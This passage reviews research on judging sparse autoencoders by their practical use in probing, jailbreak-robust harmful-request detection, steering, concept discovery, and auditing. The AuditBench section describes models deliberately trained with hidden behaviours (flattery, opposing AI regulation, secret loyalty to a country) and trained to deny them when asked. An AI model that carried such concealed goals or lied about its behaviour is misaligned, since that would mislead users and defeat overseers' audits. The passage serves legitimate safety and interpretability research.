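The pragmatic view gives up one of the original hopes for sparse autoencoders, mentioned by Paulo and Belrose, that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers verify that the model will never lie. A dictionary that is merely useful can help researchers find signs of lying, but finding none proves little if another seed or a larger width would have produced latents that this dictionary lacks.

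## Judging dictionaries by what they are useful for

Researchers can evaluate a dictionary as a tool, without knowing the model's true features, by testing whether it does better than simpler methods on a given task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They argue that if sparse autoencoders help people understand models, using them should improve results on a practical task where success is hard to fake.

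In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly argued that if autoencoders will one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared autoencoders with well-built alternatives.

### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They took Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text and trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on them, including a linear probe. For the autoencoder, they used sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. Chanin's audit later found sparse probing on 113 datasets to be one of the more reliable tests.

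If researchers try enough dictionaries, one will beat the ordinary classifiers by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues pick the best method for each task using one set of examples and measure its performance on another. They do this first with only the ordinary classifiers, then again with the autoencoder probes added to the choices. Suppose an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the first set and the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90, so they would pick the probe. If the probe then scores 0.87 on the second set and the classifier scores 0.89, adding the autoencoder has made the result worse by 0.02.

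With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers weren't surprised, since an ordinary probe already works well when it has many good examples. They had expected the latents to help under harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
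| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for 8 tasks, for example by translating them | Often worse than a linear probe |

In one of the shifted tasks, the probes were trained to recognise English sentences containing "living room" and then tested on French sentences. The best latent's AUC (the chance that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one) was 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase. This makes it a poor detector of living rooms, but it could still match a feature of the model exactly if the model represents the English phrase separately.

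Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were using only the last token, and when they also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

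### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied a single task in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and tested the probes on 3,850 from other collections, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

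Probes that used only a few latents did worse on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which had an AUC of 0.999 on them. This was unexpected, because a probe with few latents has less room to learn accidental patterns. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

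To test whether the dictionary contained the necessary information but spread it over many latents, the researchers trained linear probes on the full reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, the AUC of these probes was only 0.002 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained dictionary. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

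This doesn't fully explain why the latents did badly. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. Or it may have one that the dictionary failed to learn cleanly. Smith and colleagues think several such causes probably contributed, and that whatever the causes, the result counts against autoencoders as a practical tool for this task.

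This, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority. They speculate that the field has invested too much in the method, but still recommend it for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Steering with known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of latents in public dictionaries, so every concept came from a latent that supposedly matched it.

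For detection, the methods had to recognise texts that contain the concept. For steering, they had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($a$), followed the instruction ($b$) and was fluent ($c$). The overall score is

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a 0 on any rating makes the whole score 0, as happens when a fluent answer ignores the concept.

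One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Adding a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations steers the model. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, instead trains a small number of extra weights on examples of the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
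| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent that the concept describes | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original latents probably had poor descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders' results partly reflect this problem. But better descriptions alone might not fix steering, because the latents that detected concepts best steered slightly worse than the original ones. The linear probe steered even worse, despite being excellent at detection.

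### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders because it used badly labelled latents. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A latent counts as on for a post if it fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. To match latents to tags, the researchers used a version of F1,

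$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts with the tag on which the latent is on, $FP$ the number without the tag on which it is on, and $FN$ the number with the tag on which it is off. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a share that the researchers choose, so that rare and common tags are comparable. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 5% of posts, $w$ is then about 53, so a false alarm counts 53 times as much as a miss. This favours latents that are almost never on without the tag.

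They dropped tags with too few posts, dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though less well than prompting. When the researchers instead picked 100 latents at random and used their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing better latents and labels.

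Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they chose the steering strength separately for each latent and that AxBench used one value for all latents. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

The reply shows that some latents are good for steering, but it tests something different from AxBench. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and measured how well each method could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the latents and tags that fit each other best, and tested only those. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that it isn't among those tags. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the latents on forum tags. Prompting did better with the tags than with the original concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier, so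 LoRA might have done better with them too.

The dictionaries in the main experiment had an L0 of only about 10, and those with a higher L0 gave similar results. This is somewhat surprising, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 makes latents mix features. However, the 50 best pairs could be exceptions in a dictionary where most latents mix features.

### Why probes have the advantage

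In each of these studies, the researchers already know the concept they want to detect or produce. They can train a probe for exactly that concept on labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder must have learned a suitable latent without labels. The latents are also calculated from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. They can help only by making a pattern easier to learn from limited or unreliable data.

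Comparing a dictionary with a probe therefore gives weak evidence about whether the dictionary is right. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. A method can also do well without finding any of the model's features. In AxBench, counting words detected concepts about as well as the best latents did, without using the activations.

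These tests also share the main limitation of concept lists. Even if each of the 113 tasks used a different set of 128 latents, together they would use only about 1.4% of the latents in a dictionary of one million.

This may not matter to a practitioner. Someone who needs a filter for harmful requests should use a linear probe if it works better, whatever the true features are. But better filtering by the probe would not show what else the dictionary contains.

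### Discovering unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is given, while autoencoders are most useful when the task is to find the concept. For example, a probe can be trained to detect whether a text mentions dogs, but it can't directly find what makes people click on a headline, because nobody knows which concept to train it on.

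Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva helped develop. It trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of whole texts, such as headlines, and picks the latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks. A language model then describes each of these latents in words. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model for ideas or grouping texts by topic, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

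The other main example is research by Lindsey and others on how a language model produces its answers, using a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. The model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended the next line with "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before it began the second line, which suggests that it plans its rhymes. Changing the activations supported this explanation. When the same kind of model added 36 and 59, one unit represented adding numbers near 40 and 50, and another represented an answer ending in 5. Researchers would have found it hard to guess either of these in advance and train a probe for it.

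Peng and colleagues also explain why an imperfect latent does less harm when researchers use it as a source of ideas. Suppose a latent for surprise predicts clicks but fires on only half of all surprising headlines. It would be a poor detector of surprise, but a researcher could still get from it the idea that surprise predicts clicks. The researcher can then label every headline for surprise and test the idea without the latent.

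This is a good explanation for why autoencoders can fail at one kind of task and succeed at another, but they aren't the only way to make such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. But an ordinary linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences.

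In another dataset, the researchers used a latent for punctuation to discover that ChatGPT's text was more likely to end with a full stop than text written by people. They could also find this without the autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most strongly.

Smith and colleagues had a similar experience but drew a more favourable conclusion. One of their best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They aren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. A dictionary has an advantage here because it can show several differences between two sets of texts separately, while a probe combines them all into one direction.

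Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, to mean a concept that a researcher couldn't have named as the answer beforehand, even if the concept is as familiar as surprise. Their method relies on a short description of each latent, so a feature like the AlphaZero concepts that Schut and colleagues struggled to put into words would be much harder to find.

A useful hypothesis about headlines is also weak evidence about the language model that produced the numerical representations, because surprise may predict clicks whether or not the model uses it as a unit. The rhyming example is better evidence about a model, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. But neither example shows how many concepts the method missed, so we can't calculate a success rate from a list of successful discoveries.

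### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can calculate a success rate if they know what there is to find. In an auditing exercise, they train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country.

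The researchers trained each behaviour into some models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary conversations, and into others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a more effective method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour.

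The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under investigation and use one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
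| Having the model continue many generated texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages in many generated situations | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer to many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools required no access to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four kinds of model. This finding is more relevant to the discovery argument than the probing results are, because here nobody gave the investigator a concept to look for.

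The test still covers only one way of using a dictionary. The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, leaving out tokens where the latents had no common theme. If a secret loyalty affects the model only when a conversation turns to a certain country, the relevant latent may never fire on those prompts. The researchers also used an existing dictionary from the company Goodfire, which may lack latents for what the model learned in the additional training.

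Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced useful evidence, the investigator sometimes didn't use the tool enough, didn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. A human investigator or a more capable language model might learn more from the same latents. We therefore can't tell from the low score whether the dictionary lacked the information or the investigator failed to use it.

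The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of cases when the model had learned the behaviour from documents. The same tool helped only modestly when the model had learned from demonstrated conversations, and hardly at all after the more effective training against confessions. On average, tools that use the activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the milder training against confessions, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations.

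This makes it hard to generalise to behaviours that nobody planted. Training on thousands of examples of one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple techniques could reveal what some document-trained models had learned. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find, although it could be easier in one respect, since nobody would have trained the model to hide it. The investigator in these exercises also has the advantage of knowing that there is something to find.

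The score covers only the planted behaviour. If the investigator identifies that behaviour and makes nine other guesses, the score is the same whether those nine are wrong or describe real habits that the model picked up by accident. A dictionary could help find every planted behaviour in the benchmark and still lack latents for most of what the model represents.
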